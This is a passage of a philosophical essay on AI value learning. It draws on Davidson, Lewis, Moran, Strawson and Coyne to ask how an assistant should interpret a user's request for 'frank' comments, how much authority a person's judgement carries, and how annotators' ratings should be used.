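A crude version of charity would give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever possible. Lewis prefers to allow for the life Karl has led. If his evidence would have misled us too, we should attribute the error to him. For desires, Lewis proposes that a single set of basic values, V, should roughly account for both parties:

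our desires ≈ V(our beliefs)

Karl's desires ≈ V(Karl's beliefs)

This works well for Alice, who didn't know how to reach the bakery. But it traces differences in what people want to differences in what they believe. If Maya and her interpreter believe the same things about how comments affect a writer, the interpreter must conclude that they want roughly the same comments. Lewis says "approximately" because upbringing can also change someone's basic values, as Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. Lewis therefore advises against applying the principle too strictly.

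An interpreter who thinks students ought to want frankness will find it charitable to explain Maya's 73 gentle picks as temptation, and one who thinks writers do best with encouragement will find it charitable to explain them as taste. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue more generally that three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would interpret the same person differently, and all three would be charitable. So when an interpreter relies on charity, the outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner needs comes from the interpreter.

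Some critics call this intellectual imperialism, because it makes every foreign outlook resemble the interpreter's own. Dresner (2011), in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication*, sets out three replies:

- Most of the agreement that charity requires is about everyday matters, such as whether there is a table in the room. People can still disagree about ethics.
- The interpreter should attribute the view she would have held in the other person's position, which may be very different from the one she holds now.
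- The principle implies only that people can understand one another with enough skill, and not that they will do so easily.

The first reply leaves room for ethical disagreement, but it also means charity gives a value learner little help. Maya and her assistant could agree about every paragraph of her essay without settling which comment she would value more. The second reply deals with differences in knowledge, but an interpreter who imagines herself in Maya's position may well attribute her own values to Maya.

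In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) denies that attributing beliefs requires charity. If it did, he argues, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds would never arise, which he considers absurd. Even if he is right, an interpreter who gives up charity needs another way to separate what a speaker means from what she believes.

### Could someone's values be impossible to translate?

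The argument for substitution would be strongest if some people's concepts were so different from ours that we could not express them. Davidson argues that this idea makes no sense. The writers he criticises say that people with different conceptual schemes organise their experience differently, so nobody can translate one scheme into the other. Davidson asks how we could ever recognise such a case.

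To count someone's sounds as speech, we have to credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly do that without translating some of what they say. A defender of untranslatable schemes might reply that a language is whatever organises the world or fits experience, whether or not we can translate it. Davidson answers that we organise a closet by arranging the things in it, so a language that organised the world would have to pick out things that we can also pick out. And if a theory fits all possible experience, that just means it is true. The alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable", and Davidson thinks we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translating it into one we know.

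An interpreter can make sense of a partial failure of translation, because the successful translation around it shows where it is. But no rule or evidence can settle whether the difference lies in the speaker's concepts or beliefs.

If Davidson is right, other people can understand Maya's idea of frankness. Her assistant may still be unable to represent it, because Davidson's argument is about languages in which people can describe new things and coin new words, and the reward model that scored replies on ten named concepts can do neither.

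Davidson also concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that other people had concepts or beliefs radically different from our own. He takes this to show that the idea of such a difference is empty. A critic could conclude instead that if an interpreter has to assume broad agreement with other people to start, finding it is weak evidence that she has understood them.

### Can decision theory replace the interpreter's standards?

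Lewis and Davidson both gave a central role to decision theory, a formal theory of choice that might seem more neutral than charity if charity depends on who is interpreting. They relied on a representation theorem, a proof that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, an observer can derive numbers for how strongly that person believes and desires things. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theory can do this for real people from their behaviour alone.

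Lewis and Davidson favoured Richard Jeffrey's theory, which places fairly weak constraints on people's preferences. As a result, the preferences determine only the product of probability and utility. Suppose Maya is waiting for comments that will be either frank or gentle, and she cares only about which they will be. Let the value to her of learning nothing new be zero.

| | Probability of frank comments | Utility of frank comments | Probability of gentle comments | Utility of gentle comments |
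|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation A | 0.4 | +3 | 0.6 | −2 |
| Interpretation B | 0.6 | +2 | 0.4 | −3 |

The products are +1.2 and −1.2 in both rows. The two interpretations also predict the same preferences between any two pieces of news about which comments she will get. But she expects gentle comments under A and frank ones under B. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that the same problem arises for most pairs of things a person might believe.

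Stronger theories determine a person's beliefs but create other difficulties. Leonard Savage's theory assumes that people have preferences about acts that have the same result whatever happens, even if a meteorite kills everyone, and no such act is possible. In Savage's theory the modeller also lists the acts, circumstances and outcomes, and these lists may not match how the person thinks of her options. Richard Bradley's theory uses preferences between conditional statements. Someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef, but no choice she could make would reveal this preference.

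Lewis said that if anyone proved that two different interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly, he would conclude that some constraints were missing. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that further constraints would help. Conditions weak enough for ordinary people to meet leave too many interpretations open, while the stronger ones proposed so far either exclude ordinary people or need information that behaviour does not supply.

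They are arguing against the claim that physical facts settle what people believe and want, so their interpreter begins without understanding a word the person says. Maya's assistant could ask her which comments she expects, so the result doesn't show that it can't learn her values. But the result does suggest that an interpreter with a theory of choice must still supply categories and standards of its own.

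### Learning to use someone else's word

An interpreter who begins with her own vocabulary can still add to it. Davidson points out that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who wanted to show that Hopi and English cannot "be calibrated", used English to convey what Hopi sentences say. The robots described earlier also gained new features when their owners typed corrections.

People can also use a word before they can define it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he used it in the same sense as people who could tell the two apart. A learner could use "frank, in Maya's sense" in the same way. The learner would need a test for frank comments, such as counting the faults they name, but would treat the test as a guess about her meaning.

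Suppose the fault count agrees with Maya's own sorting on 80 of 100 comments. If the designer has defined frankness as the fault count, the learner has made no mistakes about frankness. If "frank" means what Maya means by it, the learner has made 20 mistakes, and those 20 comments are the most useful to examine.

The assistant has to rely on the fault count until Maya corrects it, so deferring to her doesn't make it any better at first. It also doesn't have to treat everything she says as infallible. She may mislabel a comment in a hurry and later agree that it wasn't frank. If the assistant accepts her reasons for changing the label, it is still using her sense of the word.

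### Winch and Taylor on understanding another society

Anthropologists face a harder version of this problem, because they may lack the practice itself as well as a word for it. E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied the Azande, a people of central Africa who consulted oracles and believed in witchcraft. According to Overing's *Introduction*, Evans-Pritchard considered these beliefs logical but mistaken, and the philosopher Peter Winch challenged him in a 1964 article. Winch began with the difficulty of making another society's institutions intelligible "in our terms" when its standards of rationality seem to conflict with ours, in a passage Lukes quotes in *Synopsis of Winch*.

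Winch thought Evans-Pritchard was judging Zande practices by the standards of European science, although the Azande were not attempting science. A value learner could make a similar error if its only categories were successful and unsuccessful ways of getting what one wants. It would then record a prayer for rain as an unsuccessful way of watering crops.

Winch's remedy was for the interpreter to keep her existing concepts and add ones she lacked, instead of fitting the other way of life within the limits of her own. A chapter on his work, *Seriously to study another way of life*, takes its title from his remark that to do so is "necessarily to seek to extend our own".

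The philosopher Charles Taylor suggested using a "language of perspicuous contrast", which belongs to neither side at the start. It describes both ways of life as alternative responses to something all people have to deal with. This avoids both imposing the interpreter's terms and assuming that a society's own account of itself must be right.

Suppose the assistant's designers sort comments on a scale from harsh to kind. Maya objects that this scale misses her point. They come to agree that any reader has to show respect for the writer somehow, and that some do it by protecting her confidence and others by trusting her with their real opinion. The designers realise that their scale was not neutral, because it put candour at the unpleasant end. Maya realises that gentle readers were not necessarily being evasive, and she may now want something slightly different.

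Maya and the designers have both learned something from the discussion. But if the designers wanted to find out what Maya valued before it, they have also changed the values they were trying to describe.

### When does a translation replace the original?

The remaining premise is that describing a view in another vocabulary changes the view. Lewis assumes the opposite in his "Triangle Principle", which requires Karl's beliefs and desires to be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours. If Karl says in his own language that snow is white, reporting this in English doesn't give him a new belief.

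Describing a person's values in different words matters only if the new description leaves something out. This is a real risk with thick values, which describe and evaluate at the same time. For example, "comments that name many faults" leaves out why Maya wants them, while "comments from a reader who says what she really thinks because she expects me to do better" might include the reason.

Maya understands the longer description, so she can check it against particular comments and say where it goes wrong, and the assistant can then change it. She can do very little with a reward gap of 0.99. A translation she can check does not replace her view, especially if the assistant keeps her original words beside it. The premise is therefore false as a general claim, although it is true when a designer discards her words and keeps only the score.

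A critic could reply that the interpreter may have shaped Maya's approval. According to Taylor, a successful interpretation makes clear a meaning that was there in a confused form. But we have to rely on our own understanding to judge whether it succeeds, and he asks what we can say to someone who does not "see" that it is adequate. A persuasive assistant creates the opposite risk, that Maya accepts an interpretation only because the assistant has taught her to think in its terms, much as some participants in the chatbot study revised their view of themselves when they read the model's reasoning. After six months of comments labelled "supportive" or "critical", she may describe her own taste in those words, and her agreement would then be poor evidence that the labels were right.

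The assistant could reduce this risk by recording Maya's own account before offering one, showing her several rival descriptions and letting her reject them all, and testing each description on unlabelled comments. These steps would not prove that the assistant had no influence on her. But teachers and friends also change how people describe themselves, without always replacing their views. The change is plausibly Maya's own if she can still state her earlier view and explain why she gave it up. If she can no longer draw the old distinction because the assistant never used it, the assistant's description has replaced her view, even though she approves of it.

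### Does alignment require language?

Maya needs language to check a description. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues more broadly that linguistic communication is necessary, though not sufficient, for any robust alignment of values. As evidence, he points out that people use language to pass on subtle norms and values to the next generation.

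LaCroix's main argument treats alignment as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for difficulties that arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). He argues that these difficulties come from unequal information more than from conflicting aims. In a standard economic model, a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that made the agent do exactly what the principal wanted, even if their aims conflicted. And parties with identical aims can still fail. If one person picks a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, the guesser will probably be wrong unless they can communicate.

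LaCroix concludes that alignment requires a way to transfer information, and that complex aims require one as flexible as language. People can combine words to make distinctions as fine as they like. For example, Maya can ask her assistant to be frank about her argument but not her spelling, even if no designer listed that option.

The guessing game is a better model of Maya's situation than the contract. In the usual economic examples, the agent has the private information, such as how skilled a worker is. Here the principal, Maya, has it, and she may not be able to put all of it into words. The result about contracts also assumes that the principal can enforce the contract, but someone might know exactly what an AI system was aiming at and still be unable to control it. LaCroix acknowledges that the result belongs to an idealised model.

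The game shows that the two players need to communicate, but they could win by holding up fingers. The case for language in particular depends on the claim that more complex aims need a richer way to communicate. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish when simpler signals stop being enough.

LaCroix also argues that fixed objective functions are brittle, like the hand-written rules of early AI. He considers learning objectives from behaviour instead, but objects that behaviour is too ambiguous and that asking people what they want is much faster. His arguments provide good support for his weaker fallback claim that language is highly valuable for alignment. They don't establish that it is necessary, partly because "robust" has no clear threshold.

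### Does a language model escape the problem?

A model trained on human language gets its vocabulary from people rather than starting with a designer's short list of concepts. Its training text contains many uses of "frank", some implying goodwill and others meaning little more than "blunt". The premise that a learner has only its own vocabulary therefore seems least convincing for such a model.

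LaCroix argues that such models learn the form of language without its meaning, and that people project understanding onto their output. But he allows that a merely functional grasp of language might be enough to resolve some kinds of misalignment. FLEX's language model showed a modest grasp of this sort when it turned a complaint about spilled coffee into a usable feature. How well a model tracks what Maya means may therefore matter more than whether it really understands her.

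The model's vocabulary comes from people in general, however, and Maya may use a word differently. Information about other people can legitimately help. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, since Karl is not a unique being. But relying on this information can replace the designer's categories with average usage. PRISM participants who asked for "factual" answers meant different things, and a model that always adopted the most common meaning would misread the other participants.

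Whether this happens depends on how the model uses the average. Suppose 80 per cent of people who ask for "frank" comments mean blunt ones, and 20 per cent mean candid comments from someone on their side. The model starts with those odds for Maya. Suppose each remark she makes about her essays is four times as likely to come from someone with the second meaning in mind as from someone with the first. After one remark, the two meanings are equally probable. The probability that she has the second in mind rises to 80 per cent after two remarks and 94 per cent after three. If the model instead treats the most common meaning as the definition, her remarks will not change how it interprets her request.

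The calculation can't help if Maya means something that neither option covers. The model would have to build a new meaning from her explanation, as a good listener might. *Charity Goes Deep* (2025), a paper on Davidson and the philosopher Stanley Cavell, suggests that this is part of ordinary speech, since competence in a language can be both deeply personal and shared. FLEX's trouble with personal preferences suggests that existing systems may not do this reliably.

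### The argument that survives

An interpreter, human or machine, has to start with its own distinctions and its own sense of what a reasonable person might want, because it has no other way to begin. This part of the argument holds. But the interpreter will replace the person's terms with its own only if it cannot add new distinctions, if it treats its existing ones as settling what the person's words mean, or if the person cannot check its description and reject it.

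A learner with a fixed list of features can't add new distinctions. An ordinary reward model gives Maya nothing she can read and dispute. An assistant that asks what she means, keeps her words and revises its account when she objects could avoid these faults. The argument does not show that such an assistant must replace her view. The hardest task for its designers would be making sure she can reject its description independently, because an assistant that talks to her every day also influences the words she would use to object.

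## Is a person's judgement evidence, or does it carry authority?

An assistant that has learned exactly what Maya means by "frank" can still treat her request for frank comments as data. Suppose students who value frankness are four times as likely as others to ask for it, and also four times as likely to submit their essays before eight in the morning. If the assistant starts with even odds that Maya values frankness, her request will raise the probability to 80 per cent. It would have reached the same figure if she had asked for nothing and submitted an essay before eight.

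By asking, Maya told the assistant what to do, so she can complain if it ignores her request, but not if it ignores the hour at which she submitted her essay.

### Believing someone

In *La parole donnée*, Boyer (2019) asks whether we believe what a person tells us or believe the person. Boyer introduces the question with the film *Blow-Up*, in which a fashion photographer enlarges a picture and finds that he has accidentally photographed a murder. In court, the photograph could prove on its own that somebody killed a man in the park.

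The evidential view of testimony treats a statement as a sign of what the speaker believes, from which the hearer may work out what is true. Richard Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that a speaker's word gives a different kind of reason. When a speaker tells you something, she openly takes responsibility for its truth, and this makes her words a reason to believe it. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

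A review of Moran's 2018 book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. If your host goes to the fridge, obviously for another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it. If he tells you there is, he has also made himself answerable to you, and you may complain if the fridge is empty.

Moran thinks the evidential view makes it hard to see why we rely on speech. A detective who learns that somebody planted a footprint to make her believe something will stop trusting it. Speakers also choose their words to make people believe things, so on the evidential view every statement should look like planted evidence, and we would do better to read people's beliefs directly if we could. *The exchange of words* (Faulkner, 2021), another review of the book, compares telling with apologising. A brain scan might show that someone is sorry, but you might still need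 her to say so, because saying it is a way of taking responsibility.

Value learning is in some ways a search for that brain scan. A learner that could already predict Maya's preferences perfectly would not need her request as evidence, but on Moran's view she would still have done something by making it.

The Notre Dame reviewer is not persuaded. People often leave evidence for our benefit, so producing it deliberately does not discredit it. Asking is the only way to find out many of a person's beliefs. An assurance is itself evidence, since a speaker who gives you the right to complain probably has good grounds for what she says. Bystanders can reason in the same way. Only the police can enforce a speed limit, but other drivers also use it to judge how fast people will go. A learner trained on records of Maya's conversations is like one of these bystanders. It may learn as much from her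 request as the assistant did, even though she wasn't asking the learner for anything.

*The epistemology of testimonial trust* describes a dilemma for assurance views. If an assurance alone gives the hearer a reason to believe something, it is unclear how an unreliable speaker's assurance could give one. If it gives a reason only when the speaker is reliable, her reliability seems to provide the whole reason. This is a serious problem for the assurance view as an account of how we learn facts, but it matters less for Maya's request, because a request is neither true nor false. The assistant needs evidence to believe that frank comments will improve her essays, but not to accept that she has asked for them.

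A careful listener can take a speaker's word and also use evidence about her. *Understanding that We're Getting Told* argues that telling is not the same as supplying evidence, but that listeners still use evidence to interpret what a speaker is doing. Faulkner adds that liars also present themselves as sincere, so a listener needs some basis for taking a statement at face value. He thinks that basis is an attitude of trust.

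An assistant that treated a person's judgement as both evidence and authority would behave differently from the learners described earlier. Suppose Maya has asked for gentle comments 20 times and today asks for frank ones. A learner that assumes fixed values counts 20 requests against one. Giving speech a higher β does not help, because it applies to all 21 requests. A designer could give recent statements more weight, which might improve the learner's predictions. But a new request ordinarily replaces the old ones, even if the speaker is likely to change her mind again tomorrow. The assistant can use its prediction to choose its words or to ask whether she is sure, and still treat today's request as the one in force.

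### Making up one's mind

Maya's sentence is also about her own mind, and we normally give people special standing on that subject. Philosophers call this first-person authority. McGeer (2007) describes a common explanation, that a person's mind already contains various states and she has a better way of finding out about them than anyone else does. If that were the whole explanation, the evidence that people misjudge the causes of their choices would weaken their authority, and a sufficiently accurate learner could take it over.

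In *Authority and Estrangement*, Moran treats the person as an agent rather than a spectator of herself. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you look at the sky rather than search your memory for signs that you believe it will. You make up your mind by weighing the reasons, and when you then say "I think it will rain", you commit yourself to the belief. Moran calls this an avowal. He writes in his preface (quoted in *Moran, Authority and Estrangement*, a 2003 MIT OpenCourseWare handout) that a person can declare a belief with "an authority that is lacking in anyone else's observation-based description".

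Maya could answer the question "Do you want frank criticism?" by looking at the 73 times she picked gentle comments and predicting that she will do so again. A learner can make that prediction as well as she can, and perhaps better. She could also think about what frank criticism would do for her writing and decide that she wants it. Only Maya can make that decision, though a learner might predict it.

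This account suits decisions better than feelings. Maya can't stop wincing at criticism by deciding to stop. If she says she will be glad of the comments tomorrow, she is predicting how she will feel, and her record may be a better guide than her word. Moran reports in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* that his critics asked what is supposed to be wrong with taking a spectator's view of oneself. Often nothing is. Maya may need her record to notice that she keeps avoiding the comments she asked for, but she still has to decide whether to keep asking for them.

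### Engaging with a person or managing her

Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, contrasts two attitudes towards other people. In ordinary relationships, we care about other people's intentions towards us. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt as much by accident as out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you would not resent the accident. When we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, we see a person as a subject for policy or treatment, to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson says that you can talk to someone you see this way, and even negotiate with him, but you cannot reason with him.

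Two assistants might send Maya the same frank comment, one because she asked for frankness and the other because it predicts that frank comments will keep her using the service. Suppose she then explains that she wants frankness about her arguments but not her spelling. The first assistant now has a more precise request to follow, while the second changes its behaviour only if her explanation changes its forecast of how long she will stay.

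Strawson was writing about human attitudes, and an assistant may have no attitudes. His contrast still applies to the assistant's designers, because they decide whether a user's reasons can change what the assistant does.

People often combine the two attitudes. A good teacher notices that a student is tired, waits until morning to discuss the essay, and then takes the student's arguments seriously. Strawson says that the attitudes are "not altogether exclusive of each other", though profoundly opposed. We sometimes take an objective view of normal adults as an aid to policy, out of curiosity, or to escape the strains of involvement. It is unclear how far the two attitudes are compatible. The philosopher Bennett says that he tried and failed to work out how far they conflict and why, and that Strawson did not take up the problem. The contrast therefore supports an objection to systems that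 do nothing with people's reasons except predict from them, but not to predicting people in general.

### What are annotators for?

Paid annotators judge replies meant for other people. Coyne distinguishes three roles their judgements might play. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to settle how the system should behave. Evidence gives the designers a reason to believe something because of what the annotators say, while authority gives them a reason to act because of who the annotators are.

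The same votes mean different things depending on whether they are treated as evidence or as carrying authority. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a reply harmful, 40 disagree, and the designers side with the 40.

- If the annotators are extending the designers' judgement, the 60 have made a mistake, and the designers can correct their labels.
- If they are giving evidence about a fact, the designers should probably change their minds. When both answers are equally likely beforehand and each annotator is independently right 60 per cent of the time, the probability that this majority is right is above 99.9 per cent.
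- If they are giving evidence about their community's views, the finding is the 60–40 split itself, and recording only the majority verdict discards the views of two people in five.
- If they have authority, a majority vote may settle what the system does without showing that the other 40 were wrong.

Coyne argues that each role calls for a different way of running the annotation.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask, for example | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
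|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' answers or with one another | A yes-or-no verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether annotators agree | A yes-or-no verdict may be enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or good judges of the community | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement, and don't use the designers' answers | Keep the percentages |
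| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Don't expect agreement, and don't use the designers' answers | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The InstructGPT researchers, who said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, used annotators to apply their judgement to more cases. They wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's 2022 team mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". It chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, did not filter them by how far they agreed about these words, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

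Coyne classifies Anthropic's approach as treating people's judgement as evidence, but letting people decide what a word means could also be read as giving them authority. The team said its goal was to evaluate training techniques, not to define the two words, so it may not have settled on any role for people's judgement.

One of Coyne's examples of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately. Whoever builds the classifier chooses which groups should determine its verdicts, and in what proportions, so the builder still holds much of the authority.

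The reason for wanting a diverse group of annotators also depends on the role their judgements play. If the aim is to reproduce the designers' views, diversity has no particular value. If the judgements carry authority, the group has to represent the population, because that is the basis of its claim to decide. If they are evidence about harm, it is more important to include people who can recognise harms that others miss, even if this makes the group less representative. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt give a parallel from primatology in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* Researchers had explained social hierarchies mainly by the behaviour of male animals, and this bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

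### Roles that undermine each other

Coyne considers some combinations of roles incoherent. Annotators can't both have authority and extend the designers' judgement, because designers who select people for agreeing with them remove the independence that authority requires. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants agree with the designers on 90 per cent of test questions, and the other 40 agree on 60 per cent. A threshold of 75 per cent excludes all 40. The remaining annotators no longer represent the applicants, let alone the public, even if they agree closely with one another, which may look like a sign of quality.

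Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because annotators can't aim at both the designers' idea of harm and the truth about harm unless the two coincide. But if the designers themselves want to follow the truth, or the community's standards, annotators extend the designers' judgement by pursuing that target. A judgement can also both serve as evidence and carry authority. Following the philosopher David Estlund, Coyne points out that we have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because courts select jurors at random.

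Designers can also mix roles without noticing. The InstructGPT team told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might judge this by company policy, another by her own opinion and a third by her community's standards, so the reward model would learn from answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low. Anthropic's team ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which made the workers' judgements less independent of the team's.

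Coyne is most concerned about companies that misdescribe what they are doing. A company might say it deferred to experts or the public when it made the important decisions itself. The annotators then seem responsible for any harm, although most of the responsibility is still the company's.

Coyne proposes separating the questions and choosing a suitable role for annotators' judgement on each. Whether a model should sound excited or neutral is a matter of style, where he thinks annotators can extend the designers' judgement. Their judgements can serve as evidence about facts when the question concerns medication doses, and as evidence about community standards when it concerns offensive words in popular songs. He recommends giving annotators authority over politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that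 there is a fact about who won, but thinks that refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

### A public system and a private life

Coyne thinks a group of annotators has authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the designers also agree, at least implicitly, to let it decide. The group then works as a "mini-legislature" for a system that many people use. Coyne acknowledges that we would recoil from giving one randomly chosen person much authority over us, but he finds a representative group easier to accept.

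Maya's authority over her own life has a different basis. Her request should count because the essays are hers and she will read the comments. She doesn't have to represent anyone or know more than other people. If a representative panel of 1,000 people preferred gentle comments, the designers would have a good reason to make gentle comments the default, but not to refuse Maya frank ones. If she worked as an annotator, her preference for frankness would give her no authority over the comments other students receive.

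The panel may still set limits. It could reasonably decide that the assistant should never help anyone write threats, whatever the user wants. Maya's authority also doesn't oblige a company to build everything she asks for. Coyne argues that designers have a strong claim to decide style because the system is their property. Maya can turn down gentle comments, but whether she can demand frank ones depends partly on what the company has offered. Once the company has offered her the choice, however, it can't use other people's ratings to make that choice for her.

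### When is collecting feedback unjust?

Some critics argue that AI systems can commit what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) summarises two forms that Fricker described in 2007. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In hermeneutical injustice, gaps in a society's shared concepts prevent people from understanding their own experiences. The paper also describes epistemic objectification, which means treating a person as a mere source of information and not as someone with her own perspective, reasons and standing.

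Giving little weight to what someone says is not in itself testimonial injustice. The learner's confidence in Maya's request fell from 90 to 53 per cent under the assumption that many students ask for frankness to seem serious. If good evidence supported that assumption, the lower figure would be fair. But the designers might, out of prejudice, have made the assumption only about students from certain countries. Quaresmini and colleagues measure this kind of harm as the gap between the credibility a speaker deserves and the credibility she gets. If Maya's request deserved 90 per cent confidence, the gap would be 37 points. In their account, such gaps become injustices when they are systematic and reflect prejudice about people's identities.

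The same test applies to annotators. A company can exclude people who click at random without doing them an injustice. It may be unjust to members of a minority, though, if it discards their ratings of insults aimed at their own group because it assumes they are too sensitive to judge such insults.

Hermeneutical injustice is rarer in feedback collection than one might expect, because it requires that the speakers themselves lack the concept they need, as people who suffered online harassment did before there was a shared way to describe it. The woman who wanted an "energetic" society had a word for her own view, even though the questionnaire did not. If people from a marginalised group have their own concepts and more powerful hearers force what they say into the dominant ones, Kristie Dotson's term "contributory injustice" fits better. A form with fixed categories can do this to such a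 group.

The charge of objectification holds only if a person is treated merely as a source of information, since everyone who asks a stranger for the time uses a person as one. An annotator who agrees to label pictures of traffic lights for pay loses little if nobody asks for her reasons. The charge is stronger when designers ask for her moral judgement, present the results as what people value, and give her no way to explain her answer or dispute the question. A chat room doesn't solve this if annotators can use it only to find out what the designers want. The charge also applies to a learner that can never treat Maya's request as more than one input to a forecast.

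Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, look for epistemic injustice by comparing how accurately a model predicts different users' preferences, instead of reporting only the average. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time for 90 users and 50 per cent of the time for another 10 has an average accuracy of 77 per cent, which does not show the 30-point gap between the two groups. They tested models on comparisons of Montreal street scenes and on ratings of jokes, and found that accuracy varied between users. They could not have run this test on several widely used feedback datasets, including Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, because those datasets do not identify who gave each answer.

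If a system predicts some people's choices less accurately than others', that is a reason to look for injustice, but it isn't proof, because people whose tastes vary from day to day are also hard to predict. Equal accuracy wouldn't rule out objectification, because a system could predict everybody's choices perfectly and still give no weight to their reasons.

### Self-deception, ignorance and expert questions

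If a person's word carries authority, we should be able to say what happens when she is wrong. Suppose Maya sincerely says that she wants frank criticism, but she has deceived herself and mainly wants other people to think she is serious. Her statement is a false description of her motives, and a friend or a learner might know this before she does. Her authority as Moran understands it is also weaker here, because her feelings have not followed her decision.

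A writer who asks for frank comments on her essays but closes most of them unread may still have good reasons for wanting them. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that, on Moran's account, someone can be self-deceived about what she believes and still have a good argument for it. The writer's right to choose what kind of comments she gets also doesn't depend on describing her motives accurately. If it did, anyone who could predict her better than she can herself would be entitled to choose for her. The assistant could give her the evidence, that she has closed eight of the last ten frank comments unread, and leave the decision to her by asking whether she still wants them.

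Ignorance of facts is an easier case. Strawson observes that when we excuse someone by saying "He didn't know", we still treat him as a fully responsible person, whereas when we say "He's only a child", we have a reason to stop treating him that way. The first kind of excuse fits Alice, who asks for directions to the fast-food restaurant because she doesn't know how to reach the bakery. The natural response is to tell her about the open building and let her choose again. A learner that silently sends her to the bakery may be right about what she would choose, but it is managing her when it could have informed her. If an assistant has no chance to tell her, whether it may act on its own conclusion is a question about override.

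A person's authority over her own life doesn't make her right about factual questions that need expertise. Neither Maya nor a representative panel can make a dose of medicine safe by deciding that it is. A pharmacist's judgement is evidence about whether the dose is safe. When she gives that judgement to a patient, she also takes responsibility for it, so the patient can rely on her word as well as weigh it as evidence. The patient still decides whether to take the medicine.

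Moral questions are harder to place, because philosophers disagree about whether one person's word can settle them for another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, "pessimists" see something wrong with relying on other people's say-so about moral issues, while "optimists" think it is no more problematic than relying on it about anything else. Coyne also distinguishes between kinds of question. He thinks the evidence role suits questions where annotators can track a standard, either one independent of opinion or one set by a community. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and there is no such standard, he recommends extension or authority. A designer who asks annotators whether a comment is cruel therefore has to decide which kind of question that is before knowing how to use their answers.

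Maya's request raises several of these questions. Whether frank comments improve students' writing is a factual matter, and an experienced teacher may know more about it than she does. Whether a particular comment is insulting depends partly on how people in her community talk to each other. Whether better essays are worth some discouraging evenings is for her to decide, though other people's answers can inform her decision.

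## What is lost when values are recorded as fixed preferences?

Suppose Maya chooses frank comments on her essays because she thinks better essays are worth some discouraging evenings. A value learner will normally record her decision as a preference for frank comments over gentle ones. That record leaves out her reasons, what she means by "frank", and the possibility that she will think differently in a year.

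Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this way of recording values dominates research on making AI systems act in line with human values. They call the approach "preferentist" and break it into four assumptions:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
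- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

Like a reward function, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, but it can also score a whole course of events at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cover many topics briefly and say they are not offering a decisive argument on any of them. They also accept that reward functions suit some narrow tasks.

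### What "frank" contains

Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the ordering could stand for a tendency to choose one option, for liking it more, or for judging it better all things considered. These can produce different orderings. For example, Maya tends to click on gentle comments and enjoys them more, but judges frank ones to be better.

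An ordering also leaves out what makes one option better than another. Frankness is a thick value, so calling a comment frank also gives a reason for praising it. A frank reader says what she thinks of the essay, so Maya can rely on what she hears. Inventing a fault therefore doesn't make a comment franker, and sincere praise can be frank too. A remark about Maya's intelligence would be rude, even if the reader meant it. A frankness score of 0.8 contains none of this, and nobody could tell from the number alone what would show it to be wrong.

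A designer could treat frankness as one feature among others and have the reward function add them up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this underestimates how much reasoning it takes to apply such concepts. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and then work out whether the action helped. To judge whether a comment is frank, one has to compare it with the reader's actual opinion, which can't be done from the text alone.

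### Sen and Taylor on choice and desire

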